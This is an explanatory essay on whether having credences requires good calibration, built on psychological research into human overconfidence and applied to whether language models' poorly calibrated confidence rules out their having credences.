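# Human overconfidence and whether credence requires good calibration

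## Credence, calibration and the argument from human overconfidence

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a proposition is true, usually measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers, statisticians and economists use credences to explain how people weigh evidence and choose under uncertainty. For decades, psychologists have asked people how sure they are of their answers and found that their confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. People are right less often than their confidence suggests, especially on hard questions. Few conclude from this that people lack credences, which suggests that a mind can have credences without being well calibrated, that is, without its confidence closely matching its accuracy. This bears on a newer dispute about whether a language model, an AI system that produces text, could have credences even though its confidence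 is often a poor guide to its accuracy.

In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum considers whether he will go to the office tomorrow. It is summer, he has no courses to teach or students to meet, and he may wake up and decide that going isn't worth the effort. He doesn't believe that he will go, but he is more confident that he will than that he won't. If he had to put a number on his confidence that he will go, it would be somewhere above 0.5.

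Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a credence. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the rate at which she would bet on it, so that someone with a credence of 0.6 would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event occurs. But people's betting varies over time, and Titelbaum reports that philosophers now tend to treat betting as one of many aspects of a credence, along with its links to desires, decisions, emotions and other beliefs. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) considers whether credences are theoretical posits that help to explain behaviour, basic states of mind, or thoughts about probability. Lennertz defends the third view, on which Amy's 50% confidence that her package has arrived is just her thought that its arrival is 50% probable.

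None of these definitions includes calibration. A bettor who loses month after month still has rates at which she bets, and Amy can think a delivery 50% probable even if her packages always come. But some connection with the truth may still be among the many links that make a state a credence, and some philosophers think it is.

### Confidence against the facts

A person is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence are true. Calibration describes confidence across many claims, so one false claim held with 90% confidence shows nothing about it. A calibrated person gets a tenth of such claims wrong.

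Coherence is a different property. A set of credences is coherent if it agrees with the rules of probability, so that someone who gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.7 gives its absence 0.3. Coherence concerns how credences fit one another, calibration how they fit the world. There is a link between them all the same, which Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, sets out. Take a coherent person with a credence of 0.8 in each of *n* claims. Write $1_i$ for a quantity that is 1 if claim *i* is true and 0 if it is false, and $c_i$ for her credence in it. Her best estimate of the share of true claims is then

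$$E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}1_i\right]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i=0.8$$

So she must expect to be calibrated, and if she treats the claims as independent, she must become more confident of this as the number of claims grows. Whether she is in fact calibrated depends on the world, and other people need not share her expectation.

Now suppose that a person answers 100 questions and attaches a confidence of either 60% or 90% to each answer.

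| Confidence | Questions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| Average 75% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 10 points |

At 60% she is perfectly calibrated and at 90% she is far off. Her overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of correct answers when the result is positive, comes to 75 − 65 = 10 percentage points. Researchers who want the size of the mismatch whatever its direction often use the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

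$$\text{ECE}=\frac{50}{100}\,|0.60-0.60|+\frac{50}{100}\,|0.90-0.70|=0.10$$

The two measures agree here only because she is never underconfident. If she had got 40 rather than 30 of the questions she answered with 60% confidence right, her average confidence and her accuracy would both be 75%. Her measured overconfidence would then be zero, but her expected calibration error would rise to 0.20.

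Neither figure reflects the fact that she is right more often when she is surer, on 70% of her more confident answers against 60% of the rest. Discrimination is the extent to which confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Her average confidence is about 76% on the answers she got right and 73% on those she got wrong, so she discriminates weakly. Someone who said 65% for every question and got 65% of them right would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, and his confidence would not help anyone tell which of his answers to trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study of how well models convey uncertainty to their users, also uses separate gaps for calibration and discrimination.

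Overconfidence in this sense means that a person's confidence exceeds their accuracy, and does not imply that they were unreasonable. Dorst reserves the word for unreasonable confidence, meaning more than the evidence warrants, and calls the mismatch with accuracy "over-calibration". The distinction matters because a person with misleading evidence can be overconfident in the first sense without having made any mistake in reasoning.

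### The argument

The argument from human overconfidence runs as follows.

1. People have credences.
2. Many of people's credences are badly calibrated.
3. So good calibration is not necessary for having credences.
4. So poor calibration alone does not show that a language model lacks credences.

The support for step 2 comes from quizzes like the invented one above. Dorst reports that on one set of questions about the populations of American cities, 200 people averaged 75% confidence and got 45% right. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

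Step 3 follows by counterexample. If people have credences without being well calibrated, then credence doesn't require good calibration. But the force of the counterexample depends on how good the calibration would have to be. The person in the table would have no credences if having them required confidence to stay within five points of accuracy, but she would qualify if her surer answers only had to be right more often than her less sure ones. Human overconfidence is therefore a much stronger objection to demanding calibration requirements than to weak ones.

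The move to step 4 depends on "credence" meaning the same thing for people and for models. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally do mean the same kind of mental state that people have, in a digital medium instead of a brain. For anyone who thinks a model could at most have a state that resembles credence, the human case has no bearing on models.

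Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that poor calibration does not rule out credences, and that applies to a thermostat as much as to a model. Showing that a given model has credences takes separate evidence, and Keeling and Street judge the evidence so far inconclusive. They discuss, for example, experiments in which researchers train a second, smaller network to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. The second network does better than chance, which suggests that the model carries information about truth, but does not show that the information takes the form of a degree of confidence attached to a proposition.

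Three positions on the human evidence differ on where, if anywhere, the argument goes wrong. Philosophers who hold that calibration is a standard for credences, and not a condition of having them, think the argument is sound. On their view, a badly calibrated set of credences is a poor set but still a set of credences, much as a false belief is a poor belief but still a belief.

Those who hold that credences must have some connection with the truth object to step 3, at least on a broad reading of it. Many of them start from interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of what it does. If someone's confidence bore no relation to how things are, it would be hard to say what she was confident *about*. They can accept that calibration may be poor, but they deny that confidence could be entirely unrelated to the truth. On their view, if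 a model had poor calibration and no discrimination either, there would be more reason to doubt that it had credences than step 4 suggests.

The remaining position disputes step 2. Its defenders point out that psychologists record the numbers people report, which may not be their credences. Dorst describes models of this kind, in which random error in the choice of questions and in people's reports makes opinions look miscalibrated although they are well calibrated overall. If that explains most of the human data, step 2 loses its support. Step 3 might still be true, but it would need a different argument.

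One could also reject step 1 by denying that credences exist. Titelbaum mentions this denial as the most radical way of settling how credences relate to ordinary yes-or-no belief. If people have no credences, their overconfidence is not a counterexample to the claim that credence requires good calibration. But anyone who takes this view has little reason left to ask whether language models have credences.

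### Four claims about calibration

Four claims about calibration are easy to confuse: that it is necessary for credence, that it is sufficient for credence, that it is evidence of credence, and that it is a standard for judging credences. A person can consistently accept either of the last two claims while rejecting the first two.

The claim that calibration is sufficient for credence looks the weakest. A printed almanac that gives, for each date, the share of past years in which it rained may be very well calibrated, but it has no beliefs. Keeling and Street quote a similar worry from researchers who work on models, that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Engineers can also calibrate a model after training. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of temperature scaling, in which engineers use a separate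 set of questions with known answers to find a correction that stretches or shrinks the model's probabilities until they match its accuracy. If calibration were sufficient for credence, this small adjustment could give credences to a system that had none.

Calibration as evidence is subtler. A finding counts as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and it is a theorem of probability that if good calibration raises the chance that a system has credences, its absence must lower that chance. Step 4 does not conflict with this. It denies that poor calibration *shows* the lack of credences, which leaves room for poor calibration to count against them to some degree. To what degree depends on how common poor calibration is among things that do have credences. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of subjects with credences would do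 badly on a certain quiz, and 80% of systems without them. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a system do badly should lower the probability that it has credences from 50% to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.8}\approx 43\%$$

which is not much of a drop. Had only 5% of subjects with credences done badly, the same result would have taken it below 6%. So human overconfidence does two jobs at once: it undermines the claim that calibration is necessary, and it weakens poor calibration as evidence against credences.

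Kahneman and Tversky state calibration as a standard in a sentence that Dorst quotes: "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated". One can accept this standard without taking a view on what a judgment must be like to exist. The argument from human overconfidence concerns the claim that credence requires good calibration and, when the discussion turns to language models, also the use of calibration as evidence.

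### Reading a model's confidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train it on huge amounts of text by repeatedly comparing these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. A base model has had only this training. To produce text, a program picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For example, if the text asks who directed *Fight Club*, the program may pick "David" and then "Fincher".

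Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, for example on human preferences or on rewards for correct answers. Raters may choose the better of two replies, or a program may check the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the training then makes replies like the successful ones more likely. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. A base model's probabilities estimate which token would come next in ordinary text, but after fine-tuning they partly reflect which replies earned approval or reward.

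Fine-tuned models are often overconfident, though not always in the way people are. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that the confidence of three models from 2024 was less sensitive to task difficulty than people's. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues also compare models with people, using questions whose clues gradually get easier, so that a confident early mistake counts against the player. But a model's "confidence" can mean any of three things, and Keeling and Street find difficulties with each.

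Token probability is the probability that the model gives to a particular next piece of text. A researcher can ask whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence that he did. The trouble is that credences attach to propositions and these probabilities attach to tokens. Suppose the model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.15 to other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" and "absolutely", 0.25 to "No", 0.05 to "probably" and 0.05 to irrelevant words. If only "Yes" counts, the credence is 0.50. If every form of agreement counts, it is 0.65. And if the researcher leaves out whatever is neither agreement nor denial, it becomes

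$$\frac{0.65}{0.65+0.25}\approx 0.72$$

None of these gives a good account of what "probably" should contribute, and rewording the question can shift all of them. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) agree that a token probability is not itself the strength of a belief, but they propose to repair the link between the two by identifying a model's credence with its total probability of assenting to a claim.

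Sampled agreement avoids single tokens. The researcher puts the same question many times and counts how many answers say the same thing. If 95 answers in 100 name Fincher, the model's confidence is 95%; if 40 name him, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%. The snag is that the spread of answers depends on a setting that the user controls, the temperature *T*. The model computes a raw score $x_k$ for each token, and the probability of drawing that token is

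$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1, the same scores give that answer 90% at 0.5 and 63% at 2. If the model's more frequent answer is right on 75% of such questions, the model is perfectly calibrated at a temperature of 1 and overconfident by 15 points at 0.5, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest that the natural choice is to use the training temperature, typically 1, and sample from the full range of tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive account of why the spread of answers should track a credence.

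Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a person or model gives when asked how sure it is. Phrases have to be translated into probabilities before they can be scored. Wang, Lam and colleagues, who study the calibration of both radiologists and language models, represent a word like "likely" by a distribution of probabilities instead of a single figure. Numbers don't need translating, but a model samples "75%" from a probability distribution, as it does the rest of its text, and might have given 90% on another try. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that training on text teaches a model how people talk about being sure, but not how reliable those people are.

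Yet stated confidence is the reading closest to the human experiments. People have no token probabilities, and asking someone the same question a hundred times would mostly test whether she remembers her first answer. The most direct comparison between people and models therefore relies on stated confidence, and whether it reflects a credence is in doubt for both. A critic who rejects step 2 because people's reports are not their credences can make the same objection to a model's reports. The critic would then have to doubt that a badly calibrated report reveals a badly calibrated credence in either case.

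## How well calibrated people are

Most of what psychologists know about human calibration comes from quizzes in which each question has two possible answers. A typical question is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants pick an answer and then state the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

Researchers score the answers in groups because a single probability has no correct value to match. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013) starts from de Finetti's view that a probability expresses a purely internal state, with no "objective" probability in the world to check it against. The chapter was first published in 1982 and reviews the research up to 1980.

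Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give typical figures from those years. When people are 70% confident, they are right about 60% of the time, and when they are 90% confident, about 75%. When they say they are certain, they are wrong about one time in five, though they are sure enough to bet on their answers. People are also overconfident when they give odds, which suggests that the problem isn't simply a misunderstanding of percentages. Plous's textbook, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes a follow-up by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which participants saw two causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, picked the more common one and gave the odds that they were right.

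How overconfident people look depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so a single figure for human overconfidence means little without the difficulty of the questions. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) asked people whether European or Asian children had made a set of drawings. Participants got 53% right, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence on questions that fewer than about 75% of people answered correctly, and underconfidence on easier ones. Several later reviews called this pattern, known as the hard-easy effect, robust.

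### Ranges, scores and comparisons with others

In interval tasks, researchers ask participants for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity, such as the length of the Nile. A calibrated person's ranges would contain the true figure 90% of the time. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that participants' ranges in earlier studies contained it less than half the time. This gap of more than 40 points is far larger than the gaps in most two-choice quizzes. Its size varies with how researchers ask the question, but Moore and Healy know of no wording that makes people's ranges too wide.

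Moore and Healy also separate three things that psychologists had been calling overconfidence:

- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five questions out of ten right when he got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that you did better than other people.
- Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, as when someone's 90% ranges contain the truth half the time.

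Overprecision is the form of overconfidence that most directly concerns credences in single propositions. Someone who gives a 90% range for the length of the Nile has, if she is sincere, a credence of 0.9 that the length falls within that range. Overplacement concerns how people compare themselves with others, so a woman can think she is the best in the class without being too sure of any one answer. Overestimation usually concerns a total score. On a two-choice question, however, overestimation and overprecision coincide, because anyone who is too sure that absinthe is a precious stone is also too sure that she got the question right. Moore and Healy consider this a defect of the two-choice method, which about 74% of the studies of overestimation had used, because researchers can't use it to tell the two apart. The defect doesn't affect the argument from human overconfidence, which depends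 only on a mismatch between people's confidence in propositions and the truth of those propositions.

To measure all three forms at once, Moore and Healy gave 82 Carnegie Mellon University students 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, the students assigned a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned the most, on average, by reporting their honest estimates. After taking the quizzes but before seeing the answers, they judged themselves as follows.

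| Quiz | Average score | Score they expected | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes the students thought they had done better than they had, but worse than others. On easy quizzes both errors changed direction. Moore and Healy explain this without supposing that anyone thinks too well of herself. Suppose a student expects a score of *m* before the quiz and comes out with an impression *y* of how it went. Her impression is unreliable, so a sensible estimate of her score *X* lies between the two:

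$$E[X\mid y]=w\,m+(1-w)\,y$$

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when her impression is less reliable. With *m* = 5 and *w* = 0.2, she estimates 1.8 if a hard quiz leaves her with an accurate impression of 1, and 8.2 if an easy quiz leaves her with an accurate impression of 9. She knows even less about other people, so her estimates of their scores should stay closer to 5. With a weight of 0.5, they would be 3 and 7. She therefore overestimates her score on the hard quiz but ranks herself below the others, and underestimates her score on the easy quiz but ranks herself above them. Moore and Healy claim only that people's judgments tend to fall between what they expected and what they have just learned, not that people follow this formula exactly.

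The students were consistently overprecise. For each prediction, Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which the student had assigned a probability closest to 90%. The students gave these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. This rate was lowest before a quiz, when the students knew least about it (55.1%), and rose to 85.6% once they had taken it. Even then they were too sure, and Moore and Healy say that their theory does little to explain why.

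The students' ranges were too narrow but still informative. After a quiz, the width of a student's range correlated at 0.54 with the error in her estimate of her own score, so students whose estimates were furthest off tended to give the widest ranges.

*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) proposes that people are too sure because they neglect many of the ways in which they could be wrong. Suppose an estimate can fail in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 5%. The chance that it avoids all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who thinks of only three of them will put the chance at 0.95³, or about 86%. Her confidence is 26 points too high, even though she gives the right weight to each possibility she considers. Nobody can think of everything, so on this account we should expect some overprecision in any reasoner who has to work from a partial list.

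Other evidence of overconfidence doesn't depend on asking people for ranges. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* examined how people adjust an estimate when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. For example, someone who would rather be early than late for a flight should leave a wide margin if she is unsure of the travel time, and a narrow one if she knows it well. Participants adjusted their estimates less than they should have given what they knew, as if they were too sure of them. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the phrase "90% range".

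### Experts, feedback and training

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. The summary of a 1981 version of Lichtenstein and colleagues' review, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), describes them as "quite well calibrated" and says they typically have several years of experience assessing probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, compared forecasters' stated chances of rain with how often it rained. The two were close at almost every level. For example, it rained on roughly 30% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 30% chance.

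Physicians' calibration can be much worse. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), doctors estimated the probability of pneumonia for 1,531 patients who came in with a cough. Fewer than 20% of the patients who received the highest estimates, about 88%, had pneumonia.

Both groups had years of training in their fields, so expertise alone can't explain the difference. Feedback probably explains part of it. A forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and learns within hours whether it rained, while a doctor may treat a cough as pneumonia, see the patient recover and never find out whether it was pneumonia. Forecasters also answer the same question repeatedly, so they can learn how often rain follows a given pattern of clouds and pressure.

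Forecasting tournaments suggest that good calibration is possible on more varied questions. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift, Minster and colleagues (2017) followed thousands of volunteers as they predicted hundreds of political and economic events over three years. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 points. Most of this overconfidence was in the most confident forecasts, and training reduced it. But the volunteers had chosen to make forecasts, they could revise their predictions as news came in, and the organisers had designed the tournament to bring out good judgment. The result is therefore weaker evidence about people's ordinary calibration than about what they can achieve.

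Laboratory training also improves calibration, within limits. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of eleven sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. But the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, perhaps because people had learned to correct their numbers for one kind of question without becoming better judges of their own knowledge. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

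Another method is to make people think about why they might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues had participants list reasons for and against their answers before stating their confidence, and this reduced overconfidence. We would expect this if Moore is right that people overlook ways of being wrong. Sieck (2007) reports that other researchers have had difficulty replicating the result, but this doesn't necessarily refute Moore, because listing reasons may not reveal most of the ways of being wrong. When Koriat and colleagues asked for every reason that came to mind, participants produced only about three on average, and they may have overlooked many more.

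Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". If a probability expresses a person's own degree of belief, a trainer who teaches her to say 70% whenever she feels like saying 90% may improve her calibration score without making her beliefs more reasonable.

### How quiz writers choose their questions

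The main objection to the quiz findings is that the choice of questions makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) makes this argument. People who write general-knowledge quizzes want to test the limits of what others know, so they leave out questions that everyone gets right and favour questions with surprising answers. For example, a quiz writer is unlikely to ask whether Berlin or Rome is further north, but may well ask about New York and Rome, because almost everyone wrongly says New York.

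Their argument starts from an account of how people answer such questions. Suppose someone has to say whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. If she can answer directly from memory, for example because she recalls that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, she says Bonn and is certain. Otherwise she looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size, such as whether a city is a state capital or has a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. She tries cues in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, until she finds one that differs between the two cities. She picks the city that this cue suggests is larger, and her confidence is the share of cases in which she has found the cue to be right. If no cue helps, she guesses and says 50%.

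Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated how reliable the football cue was for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in the 1988/89 season. When only one city in a pair had a Bundesliga team, that city was the larger 91% of the time. Someone who had learned this from experience would be 91% confident whenever she used the cue. On 100 such pairs picked at random, she would get about 91 right and be perfectly calibrated.

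Now suppose that a quiz writer goes through the same 100 pairs and keeps the 20 that he finds most interesting. These include eight of the nine in which the city without a team is the larger, and twelve ordinary ones. Her cue still gives her 91% confidence on every question, but she now gets only twelve right:

$$\text{overconfidence}=0.91-\frac{12}{20}=0.31$$

She knows what she knew before and has reasoned the same way, but the quiz writer has made her overconfident by 31 points. This is one reason Dorst treats a calibration score as a good guide to how wrong someone's judgments were but a poor guide to how rational they were. His own questions about American cities seem to be an example. Each had two possible answers, and people got them right less than half the time. It is hard to do worse than guessing unless the quiz contains many questions on which ordinary cues mislead.

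To test their account, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and formed all 300 possible pairs. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city in each pair was larger. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence | Share right when 100% sure |
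|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points | 72.4% |
| Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points | 90.8% |

The students showed the usual overconfidence on the general-knowledge quiz but none on the random city pairs. Other attempts to reduce overconfidence had no comparable effect. Half of the students read a warning that most people overestimate their knowledge, which did not change their confidence. Half could win money or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in their group, which, if anything, made them more confident but no more accurate.

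In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues explicitly told 97 new students that X% of the answers to which they gave a probability of X% should be right. Overconfidence was again around 15 points on the general-knowledge questions, and between 2 and 4 on a new random set of city pairs. So the near-perfect figure from the first experiment was partly luck, but the difference between the two kinds of question appeared again.

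After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge quiz, their estimates were too low by about one question on average, even though they had been overconfident about individual answers. On the city pairs, their estimates were too low by about nine. In both cases, they thought they had got roughly half of the questions right.

This is odd given the rule from the previous section that a coherent person's best estimate of the share of true claims equals her average credence in them. The students' average confidence was 67%, so they should have expected about 33 correct answers out of 50 on the general-knowledge quiz, but they expected about 25. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people draw on different experience for the two judgments. A student thinks about German cities when she judges a single answer and about how she usually does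 on tests when she judges her total. This may well be right, but it doesn't make the two judgments consistent. Either the students' credences were incoherent as well as miscalibrated, or at least one of the two sets of numbers did not represent their credences.

### The replies

The students may have been less overconfident about the city pairs because those questions were easier. They got 72% of them right, against 53% of the general-knowledge questions, and the hard-easy effect predicts less overconfidence on the easier set. To test whether the difference came from the subject matter, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the 300 city pairs that matched the general-knowledge questions one for one in difficulty. The students were just as overconfident on these as on the general-knowledge quiz. This rules out the explanation that people judge their knowledge of cities better than their knowledge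 of history. But it can't separate misleading questions from difficult ones, because the pairs were chosen for their low scores.

Griffin and Tversky (1992) made this reply in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They paired American states at random, so that the pairs were not chosen to mislead, and asked which state had the larger population, the higher voter turnout or the higher rate of high-school graduation. Participants were overconfident on all three questions, and most of all on graduation rates, where they got only about half right. Griffin and Tversky argue that people attend to how striking the evidence is and neglect how reliable it is. Someone with a vivid impression of a state's universities will feel sure about its graduation rate, although the impression is a very poor guide to it. Juslin and colleagues describe a burst of further studies, including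 one by Brenner, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1996), that found overconfidence on difficult questions. Many psychologists took these studies to have refuted the selection account.

Juslin and colleagues answer that these results are another instance of the hard-easy effect, which is partly an artefact of the scale. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a group that gets half of its answers right can't come out underconfident, and a group that gets everything right can't come out overconfident. A participant who ignored the questions and spread her answers evenly over the scale would average 75% confidence on every quiz. She would look overconfident by 20 points if she got 55% right, and underconfident by 20 points if she got 95% right. The switch from overconfidence to underconfidence would come at 75% correct, which is where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found it. Any random error in the numbers real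 participants give pushes the results in the same direction.

The three then reviewed studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. When they corrected for the limits of the scale and for chance variation in accuracy, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. Selected questions still produced more overconfidence than random ones, and the difference in difficulty could not explain this. They concluded that these quizzes give very little support for a general bias in how people process information. Juslin was not a neutral reviewer, because he had helped develop the selection account in the 1990s. He and his co-authors did admit that they had also paid too little attention to these problems in their own research.

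The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Gigerenzer and colleagues claimed only that random selection gives good calibration on subjects that people know from experience, where they have had the chance to learn how reliable their cues are. West German students know something about the size of West German cities, but few Americans have had much occasion to compare states' graduation rates. If their cues are bad, this will show on random pairs as surely as on selected ones. Griffin and Tversky's result is therefore evidence that the selection of questions doesn't explain all overconfidence, though selection could still explain much of it. The contrast between weather forecasters and physicians also fits this account, since forecasters have learned how reliable their evidence is from a long run of days that nobody selected.

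Moore and Healy interpret the city results differently. A random set of questions contains many very easy ones, and people tend to underestimate how well they do on easy questions, which offsets their overestimation on the hard ones. If so, an average near zero could hide errors in both directions.

### How much miscalibration remains

We can check this against the figures that Gigerenzer and colleagues published. Their first experiment yielded 27,999 answers, six-sevenths of them about random pairs of cities. Here are the answers by level of confidence, with each band represented by its midpoint.

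| Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,166 | 88.8% | 11.2 points |
| 95% | 1,629 | 81.6% | 13.4 points |
| 85% | 2,534 | 74.6% | 10.4 points |
| 75% | 2,950 | 70.1% | 4.9 points |
| 65% | 3,506 | 65.6% | −0.6 points |
| 55% | 4,036 | 63.3% | −8.3 points |
| 50% | 8,178 | 56.3% | −6.3 points |

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 1.2 points because the students' overconfidence when they felt sure nearly cancelled out their underconfidence when they felt unsure. The expected calibration error, which ignores the direction of each gap, was about 7.4 points. So even when most of the questions come from a random sample of a familiar subject, people's confidence is noticeably off at most levels, although some of this could reflect random error in the numbers they chose.

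Recent survey results are similar to those from the older quizzes. The Behavioural Insights Team found that when respondents said they were 100% sure, they were wrong 15% of the time. It counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five points of their accuracy, and only about one in five were. Almost five times as many were overconfident as underconfident. As with any quiz, these proportions would change with different questions.

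The choice of questions matters less to some of the other findings. The doctors were judging patients who came to them with a cough, not questions picked by a quiz writer, and they were wrong by almost 70 points where they were most confident. Moore and Healy's students were too sure of their predictions of their own and other people's scores on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, by 17 points on average overall. People's ranges for unfamiliar quantities miss by 40 points or more. So step 2 of the argument, that many of people's credences are badly calibrated, doesn't rest on trick questions, provided that the numbers people report express their credences. It applies less to familiar subjects, where people can be off by only a few points on average if the questions are fairly chosen or they get regular feedback. The large errors come where people know little or seldom find out whether they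 were right.

In most of these data, people are also right more often when they are more confident. The Konstanz students were right 89% of the time when they were certain and 56% when they said they were guessing, and their accuracy rose at every step in between. BIT, however, found a correlation of only 0.03 between confidence and accuracy. If that figure compares different respondents, it means that confident people knew hardly more than less confident ones, but each person could still have been right more often when surer. So even badly calibrated people usually meet the weaker requirement that confidence have some connection with the truth.

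## The view that calibration is a standard for credences, not a condition of having them

People who are wrong one time in five when they are certain still act on their certainty. This is the important fact for philosophers who treat calibration as a standard, because they take a credence to be a state that guides what someone does. They regard calibration as one measure of how well a credence guides that person's actions.

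### Belief as a guide to action

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave the classic account in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He took the degree of a belief to be roughly how far the believer is prepared to act on it. The traditional way to measure it was to offer someone a bet and find the worst odds she would accept. Ramsey thought this method was sound in principle but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person and because people differ in how much they like gambling.

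He therefore also described a choice without a wager. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right and sets off along it. Then he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Let *r* be the value to him of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *f*(*d*) the cost of walking a distance *d* to ask. If *d* is the furthest he would walk, asking and not asking are equally good in his eyes, so his degree of belief *p* that he is on the right road satisfies

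$$r-f(d)=p\,r+(1-p)\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-\frac{f(d)}{r-w}$$

If the wrong road would delay a traveller by an hour and he would give up at most 15 minutes to ask the way, his degree of belief that he is on the right road is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. The calculation doesn't depend on how often he picks the right road. A traveller who is wrong half the time but would still give up only 15 minutes also has a degree of belief of 0.75.

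Ramsey brings in frequency only when he asks which degree of belief would be best. He says that we can praise or blame a single opinion only for being true or false, but that we can also judge the habit that produced it. His example is a person who sees a yellow toadstool and concludes that it is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

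For example, suppose 30% of yellow toadstools are harmful, and a hungry walker gains 1 unit from eating a safe one and loses 9 from eating a harmful one. Eating is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 10%. If she puts it at 5%, she will eat and lose an average of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 units per toadstool. If she puts it at 90%, she will rightly refuse. But if she stood to lose only 1 unit from a harmful one, she would still refuse, and miss an average gain of 0.4 units. Only a degree of belief of 30% leads to the right choice whatever the gains and losses.

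Ramsey's criticism of the walker's habit makes sense only if she has a degree of belief. The habit is bad because it makes her 95% confident that the toadstool is safe, and she eats it. If the mismatch with frequency meant she had no degree of belief, her habit would have produced nothing to criticise, and we would need some other explanation of why she ate.

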